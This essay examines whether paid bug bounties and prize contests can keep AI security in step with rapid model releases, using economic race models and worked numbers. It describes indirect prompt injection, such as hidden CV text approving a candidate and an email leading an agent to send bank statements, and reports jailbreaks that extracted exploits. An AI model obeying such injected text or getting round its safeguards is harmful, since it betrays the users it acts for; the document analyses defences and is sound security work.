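# Can markets for finding flaws in AI systems close the gap between deployment and security?

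## Paying outsiders to break AI systems

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report in its products. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that lets someone make a system do harm or reveal what it should protect. Software companies have run bounties since the 1990s, and AI companies have since adopted them. Some cover the websites and servers around a model, and others cover the model's own behaviour. AI companies have also added prize contests and invitation-only programmes.

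AI companies release models before anyone knows all the ways to break them, and the search starts again with each new release. Paying outsiders to find flaws might shorten how long the public uses a breakable system. Whether it does depends a good deal on how closely AI flaws resemble the software bugs that bounties were developed for, and they do so only in some ways.

### Jailbreaks, injections and ordinary bugs

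A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its safeguards should block. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a poison but answer when the request is reworded. A narrow jailbreak depends on the details of one question. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests, such as questions about pathogens as well as poisons, and once one person finds it, everyone else can copy it. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the rules under which the maker of the Claude models pays for jailbreaks, makes the same distinction and offers money only for universal ones.

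In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads, and those instructions take control of the agent. An agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by browsing or sending email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate puts invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. Someone who types a jailbreak wants the forbidden output, whereas the recruiter is cheated without having typed anything wrong. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, draws the same distinction according to whether the attacker controls the user's own input or an outside resource that the system consumes.

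SQL injection, an ordinary software bug, can be fixed completely. It happens when a web page asks for something like a surname, a visitor types a database command instead, and the carelessly written page lets the database run it. Programmers can rewrite the query so that the database can only treat the typed text as data, and the attack then fails every time. A language model has no equivalent fix, because it receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. This is why David C thinks prompt injection may never go away in the sense that SQL injection can. Filtering for suspicious phrases doesn't help much either, since an attacker can always rephrase. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly look like the persuasion that con artists use on people.

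A model's behaviour is also probabilistic. The same input can produce a refusal on one try and compliance on the next, so testers and builders measure how often attacks succeed. OpenAI (2026) accepts a report that outside text can hijack one of its agents only if the hijack works at least half of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that, in results OpenAI published in August 2026, its GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that an automated attacker generated, and more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. One success in two thousand is a good score, but it is not equivalent to closing a bug, because an attacker with a script can easily make two thousand attempts.

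Nobody can write down every answer a chatbot ought to give, so testers also can't check a model against a full specification, the way a programmer can check a payroll program against the tax tables. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines an AI flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", and many policies could count as implicit. Paid testing for universal jailbreaks deals with this by setting a fixed test. In the protocol that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, testers receive eight harmful questions and look for one method that gets detailed answers to all of them. A language model then marks each answer against a rubric, and the answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the marks that a model without safeguards would earn. The choice of threshold therefore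 affects how many flaws are counted.

Some security people think all this is overdone. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes the view that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. That seems right for leaks, where somebody can point to the leaked record, but it helps less with jailbreaks, where the harm depends on what a person does with the text.

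### Who is involved

In the example of the recruiter's CV tool, the builder is the company that developed the language model and decides when to release it. A deployer uses that model in its own service, as the firm selling the screening tool does here. The recruiter is the user. The candidate with the invisible text is the attacker, a word that also covers people who look for flaws to sell to someone who will exploit them. A tester tries the same trick to report it, usually for pay. A platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd often acts as an intermediary between the tester and the company, signing up testers and handling their reports.

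An outside tester can't always tell which company is responsible for a flaw. People can use the same Claude model through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, how the tester accessed it and the tester's location. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

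### From discovery to fix

Suppose a tester suspects that one customer of an AI service can open another customer's files, which would be an ordinary software bug. Under the rules of Anthropic's public security bounty, dated 7 May 2026, the tester first reads the scope, which lists the systems and kinds of flaw eligible for payment. The rules forbid attacks on other people's accounts, so the tester opens two accounts and tries to read one from the other, using a HackerOne email address that lets Anthropic trace the test traffic. If this works, the tester does no more than is needed to prove the flaw, then writes a report with steps others can follow and a working demonstration.

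Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. Staff then triage it, which means checking whether it is real, new and serious, and passing it to someone who can fix the problem. They repeat the reported steps and pay nothing if they can't reproduce the problem. They also look for earlier reports, because only the first one earns a reward, and they pay once for several symptoms of a single underlying fault. OpenAI's equivalent programme rates seriousness on a scale that Bugcrowd maintains, then adjusts the rating for likelihood and impact at OpenAI's sole discretion. After triage, the company pays and its engineers change the code. Anthropic promises to act promptly but sets no deadline for the payment or the fix.

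Meanwhile, Anthropic asks testers to keep quiet until it has given written confirmation, and OpenAI aims to permit publication within 90 days of receiving the report. In return, both offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow the rules. Testers have reason to want that promise in writing. Communications of the ACM's *Bounties Mount for Bugs* recounts how Kevin Finisterre found that the drone maker DJI had left the keys to customers' stored data on a server. DJI agreed that the find could earn $30,000 if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, but it also suggested that his access might have broken American computer-crime law, and Finisterre turned down the money.

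A model flaw can go through the same steps. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an agent that a user has asked to answer overnight email. One message contains text that leads the agent to look up the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. A tester who reproduces this can report it to OpenAI's safety bounty, where two teams share the triage and may move reports between the safety and security programmes. To confirm the flaw, they have to run the attack repeatedly and count how often it works. There is no faulty line of code to change, but the builder can train the model to ignore such text, update the monitors that try to catch it, or make the agent ask before it sends anything. The first two make the attack less likely to work, and the third gives the user a chance to stop it. OpenAI describes its defence against prompt injection as continual strengthening,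 much like the fight against online scams.

Bounty rules written for software are a poor fit for flaws in AI models. OpenAI's security programme credits the first person to report a unique flaw "that leads to a code or configuration change". OpenAI excludes model safety issues from the bounty because it does not consider them discrete bugs that anyone can fix directly.

A method that breaks one company's model may also break its competitors' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with one another. A tester who wants to alert every affected developer has to fill in a separate form for each, and one who reports to a single developer may leave the other systems vulnerable.

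### Who buys

In the simplest arrangement, the company that builds an AI system runs its own bounty. It sets the scope, judges the reports and pays. Piao and colleagues looked at 264 companies with substantial AI products and found that 40% ran a paid bounty. Thirty-five companies ran theirs independently, and ten had private programmes open only to invited testers. About 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying for them, and 36% had no public channel for reports.

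Many companies have a hosted platform administer their bounties. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told Communications of the ACM that it used to take companies immense effort to build a system for checking reports, getting each to the right team and tracking response times. A platform sells that system, along with access to a crowd of registered testers. The crowd can be a drawback as well as a benefit. More than 4,500 people signed up for OpenAI's first bounty within about two months, many of them new to the work, and Bugcrowd's founder called the early response "noisy" in The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. By mid-June 2023 the programme had accepted 50 flaws. The builder still decides what is in scope, so a hosted bounty differs from a self-run one mainly in who administers it.

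A prize contest has a closing date, set targets and a fixed pot of money. Entrants compete with each other to break the model, and the organiser learns how it holds up when hundreds of people attack it at once. Gray Swan (2024), an AI security company that runs such contests, describes them as a controlled way to measure what will happen when a model is released to the public, which it thinks professional testing can't predict.

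The remaining buyers don't control the product. A third-party buyer takes reports on other companies' systems. Mozilla's 0DIN, one of the reporting channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, accepts them for any AI system. A broker buys a flaw to resell it to a government that wants to use it or to other attackers. The flaw keeps its value only while the system's builder doesn't know about it, so each of these sales makes a fix less likely.

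Red teams do much of the same work. NIST defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often by adversarial methods. The members are employees or contractors, and the company pays them for their time whether or not they break anything. A bounty pays for results, so a tester who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. OpenAI lists internal and external red teams separately from its bounty and says they have spent thousands of hours on prompt injection. Usage varies, though, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* calls its bounty participants red-teamers.

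### From software to models

In 1983 the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle, or "Bug", to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. Few companies copied the idea, according to the security company Duo, until Netscape offered cash and merchandise for security bugs in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. The University of Fribourg dates that offer to 10 October 1995. Mozilla started paying for bugs in 2004 and Google in 2010. Microsoft's executives vowed never to pay, according to Luta Security, whose founder later launched Microsoft's first bounties. They had a decent reason, because researchers were already sending the company several hundred thousand bug reports a year for free. HackerOne and Bugcrowd began running bounty programmes for other firms in 2012, and by 2016 the US Department of Defense was a customer.

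The first bounty for a model's behaviour was for finding bias and had little to do with security. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, Twitter (2021) ran a contest, with prizes paid through HackerOne, for people who could show harmful bias in the algorithm it had used to crop photographs. The company kept the contest separate from its security bounty and warned that it would close any bias report submitted there. The lack of a specification was a problem here too. In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, two of the staff behind the contest wrote that the hardest part had been the grading rubric, which had to be concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to admit harms nobody had thought of.

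OpenAI opened its security bounty program on 11 April 2023, with Bugcrowd managing submissions and rewards (OpenAI, 2023). The program covered the infrastructure around ChatGPT but not the model's outputs. By March 2026, it had rewarded reports of 409 flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Jailbreaks have their own, more private market. In August 2024 Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications to attack an unreleased safeguard system, with rewards for universal jailbreaks. Another round ran until 18 May 2025, and an ongoing version of the programme now takes applications at any time. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which covers even jailbreaks that Anthropic has since fixed. Gray Swan instead opened its contests to the public. The first began on 7 September 2024 and drew 631 participants against 25 models, and on 28 October Gray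 Swan launched the Arena, a permanent platform for the same format.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty, a public programme for AI-specific risks such as hijacked agents, including cases that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for them on subjects such as biological risk. On 7 May Anthropic (2026) closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and sent testers to its public security bounty instead. That bounty covers infrastructure and code, and people who find jailbreaks can report them by email.

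## The gap between deployment and security, and the argument for a market

The complaint that companies release AI systems faster than they secure them can mean at least three things: that individual flaws go unfixed for too long, that products are released with too many undiscovered flaws, or that new releases add flaws faster than engineers fix them. Paying testers can improve one of these while another gets worse.

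### Three measures of the gap

A flaw's exposure window is the time it remains exploitable and unfixed in a system the public is using. It can last decades. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, cites a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that went unnoticed for 27 years until an Anthropic model found it.

The window can also close without a repair. Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that got Anthropic's new Fable 5 model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it worldwide. The suspension ended the exposure, but only by taking the model away from everyone. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the model returned almost three weeks later, on 1 July, with an improved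 classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

The stock of undiscovered flaws at release is harder to measure, because searchers have to infer it from how many they keep finding, and that can mislead them. Mozilla has spent 2026 searching its Firefox browser for bugs with successive Claude models. Its engineer Brian Grinstead, quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), said that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. But Mythos 5.2 then roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures, so part of the apparent decline must have come from the limits of the earlier models.

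A perfect test score has a similar weakness. Google reports in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that its model resisted every attack in a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection, with real-time safeguards on and the model at its highest thinking level. This result is much stronger evidence about the attacks in the benchmark than about attacks nobody has thought of. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, that despite all the company's testing "there's nothing that can replace hundreds of millions of users". If he is right, some flaws will be discovered only after the public is exposed to them.

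The gap can also be measured by comparing how many flaws releases add in a year with how many engineers fix. The Internet Governance Project calls bug bounties a "flow" mechanism because they keep paying people to look for flaws as software changes. It considers the accumulated flaws in old code a separate problem, better suited to a coordinated effort such as Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a restricted model to search their own systems.

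### What better finding does to the backlog

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a builder makes four releases a year and each adds 100 flaws. If testers find 60% of the new flaws, they find 240 a year. If engineers can fix only 200 a year, better testing would add to the backlog of known flaws without increasing the number fixed.

| Flaws per year | Testers find 60% | Testers find 90% |
|---|---|---|
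| Added by releases | 400 | 400 |
| Found | 240 | 360 |
| Fixed | 200 | 200 |
| Growth in unknown stock | 160 | 40 |
| Growth in known but unfixed stock | 40 | 160 |
| Growth in all unfixed flaws | 200 | 200 |

Finding more flaws cuts the growth of the unknown stock by three quarters, but the extra 120 flaws join the queue of known ones, so the total still grows by 200 a year. Let *r* be releases per year, *n* flaws per release, *p* the share that testers find and *f* the number that engineers can fix per year. The unknown stock grows by *rn*(1 − *p*) and the known but unfixed stock by *rnp* − *f*. The total grows by *rn* − *f*, which doesn't depend on *p*.

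That result holds only when testers find at least as many flaws as engineers can fix, which is 50% in this example. If testers find fewer, engineers have spare time and can fix every extra flaw reported. Finding more than 50% lengthens the queue. If engineers take reports in the order they arrive, a flaw reported at the end of the first year waits 73 days for its fix when testers find 60%, and 292 days when they find 90%.

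Finding more flaws helps more than this suggests, because engineers can choose what to fix first. Suppose 40 of the year's 400 flaws are serious and testers find them at the same rate as the others. If engineers always fix serious flaws first, 16 serious flaws remain open at the end of the year when testers find 60%, and 4 when they find 90%. The total number of open flaws is still 200 in both cases. The benefit depends on someone sorting the reports correctly and on the queue staying secret, since a list of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers.

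Changing the pace of release affects the total much more. With eight releases a year and the same engineers, the total grows by 600 a year instead of 200.

### How fast the releases come

Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026 and has already replaced it with Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight launches in ten days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and Hydrogen on the 12th. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the 17th, and Google released Neon on the 18th.

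The busy November continued a longer trend towards more frequent releases. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a major model every 73 days in 2023 and about every 18 days in 2026. In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala counted 44 models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week.

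These counts somewhat overstate the work testers face. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some models also arrive slowly. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) noted that Google's flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, still had not arrived in September.

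Even so, the rapid replacement of models is awkward for a bounty. Argon's replacement arrived after 48 days. OpenAI's target for permitting publication is 90 days, so a tester who reported a flaw in a model like Argon on its first day could still be waiting to describe it publicly when the next model came out.

Customers also switch models quickly. TechRadar's *'Teams are moving to new models'* (2026) reported data from Vercel, which routes software teams' requests to AI models. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. A fix that takes three months therefore protects a model that many teams have already left. But some teams stay, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was still among the most widely used paid models in Vercel's data, alongside its successor, Haiku 5.5.

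The stock-and-flow example assumes that flaws outlast the release that introduced them. If a builder withdraws each model when it releases the next, flaws unique to the old model disappear with it, including any that engineers spent months trying to fix. Testers then start again on the new model, which may have different flaws.

### Why a new model can undo earlier testing

Training a new version of a model can change its responses to requests that nobody was trying to affect. Builders also adjust the safeguards around the model. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That may well be true, but a tester who had mapped what the old version blocked would need to check the new one.

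*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the clearest measurement, from an experiment in which an AI model attacked three Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models rated it harmful. All three Claude models faced two kinds of attack, one that adapts to the target's responses and one that makes a single attempt at persuasion. These attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, which came out at the start of September according to *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* (Kelly, 2026).

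Persuasion accounted for most of the reversal. It worked on 0.42% of requests against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. The same update improved child safety, where the success rate of adaptive attacks fell from about 10% to about 5%.

The exact size of the change is uncertain. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and defends the direction of the result more than its size. Fable 5 also answered only 56% of the requests, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1, so it had fewer chances to give a harmful answer. Among the requests each model did answer, the rates for adaptive attacks are closer, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, but the rates for persuasion remain far apart, at 0.7% and 9.5%. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a model in a real product.

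Newer models tend to be harder to break. *SoK* (2026), an academic review of jailbreak research, reports that attack success was 40.2% lower for newer models on a standard set of harmful requests and 36.0% lower on a fresh set designed to have little overlap with it. The improvement on the fresh set suggests that builders haven't simply trained their models on the standard requests. Still, some recent models in the review failed as much as 63% of the time. A builder can therefore expect some progress from one generation to the next, but can't assume that a particular update has preserved earlier gains.

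### The argument for a market in six premises

The argument for paying outsiders is that it raises the share of flaws found, that finding flaws leads to fixing them, and that releases don't speed up enough to cancel the gain. Six premises have to hold for builders' own spending to close the gap this way.

1. Outsiders find flaws that the builder misses. Amazon's researchers did so with Fable 5. There is also some evidence that different searchers see different things. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found, Help Net Security reported. The premise would be false if most valid outside reports described flaws that the builder already had on file, or that its own staff would have found just as soon.

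2. Payment leads outsiders to report flaws, and not to sell them, publish them or ignore them. It fails if the same people would have reported for nothing, as many did at Microsoft before it had bounties. It also fails if testers with minor finds take the reward while those with the most damaging ones go to brokers. A rise in the number of reports after a rise in rewards wouldn't settle the matter, because the extra reports might all be minor.

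3. Builders can check reports at a bearable cost. This is a claim about the price per real flaw, including the staff time spent on false and duplicate reports. If that price is higher than the cost of finding the same flaw in-house, or than the harm it would have done, the premise is false.

4. Builders fix reported flaws before attackers use them, and fixing them lowers total harm. Evidence that attackers mostly exploit flaws already sitting in builders' repair backlogs would refute the first half. The second half can fail even when every fix is prompt. An attacker who has 1,000 equally good ways into a system needs only one, so removing 200 of them changes very little. Removing 200 out of 210 might change a lot, as might a single fix that blocks a whole family of attacks. What would count against the premise is a builder that fixes flaws steadily and sees no fall in successful attacks,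 or in what they cost to carry out.

5. Builders do not respond by releasing sooner or testing less. In the worked example, suppose the improvement in finding from 60% to 90% makes the builder confident enough to add a fifth release each year. The unknown stock then grows by 50 a year, well below the original 160, but the total of unfixed flaws grows by 300 a year instead of 200. The premise would be false if builders that opened or enlarged a bounty then cut their own testing, or brought releases forward, by enough to cancel its benefit. This is hard to observe at a time when nearly every builder is releasing faster anyway. It would take a comparison with similar builders that had not changed their bounties.

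6. Builders lose enough from unfound flaws to fund the search. A builder that looks only at its own accounts will pay up to what a flaw would cost it, and users or bystanders may bear much of the harm. The premise would be false if flaws did serious damage to other people and builders' spending on testing barely moved. The first five could still be true in that case, but someone other than the builder would have to pay.

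## Where the interests of builders and testers meet and part

A bounty doesn't depend on goodwill, because builders pay to avoid bigger losses and most testers take part for money or reputation. Builders and testers have aligned incentives when each party's best choice for itself also lowers expected harm, compared with having no bounty. Expected harm is the chance that someone exploits each flaw multiplied by the damage that would follow, added up across all flaws. The damage includes what users and bystanders suffer as well as what the builder loses.

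Builders' and testers' interests can align on one decision but not on another. A reward that makes a tester search harder lowers expected harm. The same reward raises expected harm if it leads the tester to withhold a finding until the price goes up, or leads the builder to skip a week of its own testing.

### What each side gains and gives up

The builder pays rewards only for real flaws, and it learns about them privately, with time to prepare a fix. In return, its staff must check the reports, and it invites strangers to attack its systems. The tester can gain cash, a reputation that may lead to better work, and protection from lawsuits. But the tester risks working unpaid if somebody else reports the flaw first, accepts limits on publishing, and gives up whatever a broker would have paid.

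Suppose an exploited flaw would cost the builder $1 million, and a broker would pay the tester $20,000 for it. Any reward between those figures leaves both better off and keeps the flaw away from attackers. They disagree about the price within that range. The builder has most of the bargaining power because a report has to include working instructions, so the builder's staff can start on a fix after reading it, whether or not the builder pays.

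The builder also decides how serious the flaw is. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang address this in a note in *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (2024, revised for journal publication in 2026), an economic model of bounties. If the builder wrongly downgrades a severe flaw with probability φ, the tester can expect only (1 − φ) times the full reward. If a downgraded report pays nothing, a one-in-four chance of a downgrade reduces the expected value of a $30,000 reward to $22,500. Testers who expect this will spend less time on severe flaws, even if the downgrades are honest mistakes. The paper's formal results assume that φ is zero.

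Builders also set their prices alone. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the midpoints of its security rewards for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT now goes up to $30,000, with up to $100,000 for exceptional findings. Such increases give testers a reason to hold back reports, since anyone who had waited until November to submit one would have earned far more for it. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by applying the new rates to reports awaiting an award and topping up awards from the previous 30 days.

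Builders also save money by narrowing a bounty's scope, but attackers can still exploit the excluded flaws. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety bounty excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known. OpenAI understandably doesn't want to pay a hundred people for the same discovery, but attackers prefer easy flaws. The rule that an agent hijack must work at least half the time has a similar effect. A hijack that works 40% of the time earns nothing, but an attacker who tries it on 1,000 users can expect about 400 successes.

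Testers can also take advantage. They can split one fault into several reports, which is why Anthropic pays once for several symptoms of a single cause. They can describe a minor flaw as critical, or submit dozens of weak reports in the hope that some pay. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, told Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that the share of submissions describing real flaws had fallen from over 15% to below 5% in 2025, and he has since closed the bounty.

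Builders respond with restrictions that also block good testers. Sims reports in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* that Apple limited how many reports one person can have open, to protect its bounty program. Bynario, a seven-person security company, had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in three weeks. When it tried to report five of them, including one that let an attacker take full control of a Mac, the limit initially blocked it. Testers can ask Apple for a higher limit, and Apple has since contacted the company.

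### A race for the same flaws

Gal-Or and colleagues treat a bounty as a race between testers and attackers. The builder moves first, and everyone else responds.

1. The builder commits to a release date and to its rewards, with a larger one for severe flaws. Waiting longer leaves fewer flaws in the product, though each extra week of testing removes fewer than the week before. Waiting also costs sales.
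2. Testers and attackers see the date and the rewards, then choose how hard to search. Doubling the effort quadruples its cost to them. Less skilled testers look only for minor flaws, so the race for severe ones is between expert testers and attackers.
3. Whoever finds a severe flaw first wins. A tester collects the reward plus some gain in reputation. An attacker collects the profit from exploiting the flaw, and the builder suffers a loss.

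Even an attacker who comes second earns nothing, because Gal-Or and colleagues assume that the first attack alerts the builder, which then fixes the flaw. They solve the game backwards, first working out how testers and attackers would respond to any given date and rewards, then choosing the combination that brings the builder the most profit.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) extends the model to include the cost of checking reports and restates each searcher's chance of being first. There are *n* expert testers and *m* attackers, making *s* searchers in total. Each tester searches with effort *α* and each attacker with effort *μ*.

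Chance that a given tester is first = (*s* − 1)*α* ÷ (*s* × ((*n* − 1)*α* + *mμ*))

Chance that a given attacker is first = (*s* − 1)*μ* ÷ (*s* × (*nα* + (*m* − 1)*μ*))

Each formula compares one searcher's effort with the combined effort of all the others. If 10 testers and 5 attackers all search with effort 1, each attacker's chance of reaching a given severe flaw first is 14 ÷ (15 × 14), or one in 15, so the five together reach a third of the severe flaws first. If the testers double their effort and the attackers don't change theirs, each attacker's chance falls to 14 ÷ (15 × 24), or 3.9%. The attackers' combined share is then 19.4%, and the testers' is 81.2%. The two shares add up to slightly more than 100% because of a defect in the formulas that Oyama and colleagues point out, but the error here is under one percentage point.

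If the testers double their effort again, the attackers' share falls to 10.6%. This second doubling takes fewer flaws away from attackers than the first did, and it adds four times as much to the testers' costs.

Real attackers might change how hard they search when testers' rewards rise. Suppose both sides have the same effort costs, and a tester's total reward starts out equal to an attacker's gain. If the builder then doubles the tester's total reward and each side makes its best choice, testers search about 57% harder, while attackers, seeing worse odds, search about 25% less. The attackers' share ends up at 18.7%, close to the figure with fixed effort. However, doubling the total reward may require much more than doubling the cash. If a tester values reputation as highly as the original cash reward, the builder has to triple the cash.

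### The most profitable reward

Gal-Or and colleagues derive most of their results from a simpler version of the race, in which a searcher's odds depend on the difference between that person's effort and the average of the others'. There, the builder's most profitable reward for a severe flaw is

*p* = ½(*L* + (*c* ÷ *b*)*W* − *r*) − *c*(*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* − 1) ÷ (2*mK*)

where *L* is the builder's loss when an attacker gets there first, *W* the attacker's gain, *r* the value of reputation to the tester and *K* the chance that a severe flaw remains at release. The letters *c* and *b* stand for how costly effort is to testers and attackers.

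If effort costs both sides the same, the reward under the formula rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar of loss to the builder or gain to the attacker, and falls by 50 cents for each extra dollar that reputation is worth to the tester. A builder that makes its testers keep quiet, as Anthropic does in its jailbreak programme, gives them less chance to build a public reputation. Under the formula, it should pay them more, but only enough to make up half of what they have lost.

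*L* covers only the builder's own loss, so harm to users counts only if it costs the builder money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If a flaw does $10 million of damage and the builder bears $1 million of it, the reward is based on the $1 million.

In the model, a bounty raises the builder's profit whenever a positive reward is worth offering. This is unsurprising, because the builder could always set the reward at zero and the basic model includes no cost for running the programme or checking reports. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that some builders will do better without a bounty once the programme has a fixed cost.

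Part of the builder's profit from a bounty also comes from keeping flaws private. Without a bounty, a tester may publish the flaw, which embarrasses the builder and may alert attackers. The model assumes that a bounty eliminates this risk because testers agree to report privately. Users may benefit less, because they lose a warning that could have led them to protect themselves. Earlier research that Gal-Or and colleagues cite found that public disclosure makes companies fix flaws faster, so private reporting also puts less pressure on the builder to act quickly.

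### Why a bounty can bring the release forward

By testing for another week before release, a builder avoids the losses that the flaws it removes would have caused. A bounty lowers the average loss from each remaining flaw, because attackers find fewer of them first. The last week of testing therefore saves less than it would without a bounty, while the delay still costs just as much in lost sales. Once the delay costs more than the testing saves, the builder makes more money by releasing earlier.

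Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new product has eight severe flaws and each week of testing finds half of the remaining ones. A week's delay costs the builder $250,000, and a flaw that attackers find first costs it $900,000. Without a bounty, attackers are first to find a third of the surviving flaws, so a surviving flaw costs the builder $300,000 on average. Now suppose a $50,000 reward doubles the testers' effort. The attackers' share drops to 19.4%, and the average cost of a surviving flaw falls to about $215,000, including rewards.

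| Builder's plan | Severe flaws at release | Flaws attackers reach first, on average | Builder's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty, three weeks of testing | 1 | 0.33 | $1,050,000 |
| Bounty, three weeks of testing | 1 | 0.19 | $965,000 |
| Bounty, two weeks of testing | 2 | 0.39 | $931,000 |

The builder's cheapest plan is to test for three weeks before release without a bounty, or two weeks with one. If the builder kept to its original release date, the bounty would cut the number of flaws that attackers reach first by about 42%. Releasing a week early saves the builder another $34,000 but leaves attackers with more flaws than if there had been no bounty. The incentives are misaligned on this decision because the builder's best choice raises expected harm.

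Other numbers give a better result. With these shares, the bounty still leaves attackers with fewer flaws unless the earlier release raises the number of severe flaws by more than about 71%. Releasing a couple of days earlier probably won't raise it that much.

Gal-Or and colleagues have become more cautious about this result. In their 2024 preprint, they wrote that a company with a bounty "will definitely release the software earlier", and with more potential flaws. They warned of moral hazard, meaning that a builder might rush a release because it expects testers to catch the problems afterwards. In a 2025 conference abstract, they still described bounties as pushing companies towards faster and riskier launches. The 2026 journal version keeps the mathematical result but confines it to the basic model. They now stress that slow fixes or a flood of poor reports can weaken or reverse the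 result, and they present bounties as an addition to a builder's own testing. The narrower claim seems right to me as a reading of the mathematics, because the basic model leaves out the delays that would make an early release dangerous for the builder.

This undermines the fifth premise of the argument for a market, that builders don't respond by releasing sooner or testing less. In the basic model, they release sooner whenever a bounty is worth offering. The premise is defensible only if it means that the response is too small to cancel the benefit. Gal-Or and colleagues don't settle whether that is true, because they calculate the builder's profit and leave the effect on users to later research.

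### Attackers who change sides

In the race model, nobody switches between testing and attacking. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a paper in *Management Science*, lets people choose between the two according to what pays. It calls the result "coopetition", a mixture of cooperation and competition, because a company that offers a bounty recruits people who might otherwise attack it. The company also searches for the flaw itself. Each searcher's chance of finding it first is that searcher's effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a fixed amount for the difficulty of the search.

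Suppose the reward for reporting a flaw is $25,000. Someone who could make only $2,000 from misusing the flaw might never have looked for it, but will now search for it and report it. The paper calls this protection delegation, because outsiders take over part of the work of searching. Someone who could make $20,000 might have attacked, but will now report the flaw because the reward is larger. The paper calls this attack diversion. Someone who could make $500,000 will still attack.

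Attack diversion is powerful because it both removes an attacker and adds a tester. In the earlier race between 10 testers and 5 attackers, persuading two attackers to change sides would cut the attackers' share from a third to 20%, without anyone searching harder. Doubling the effort of all 10 testers had about the same effect.

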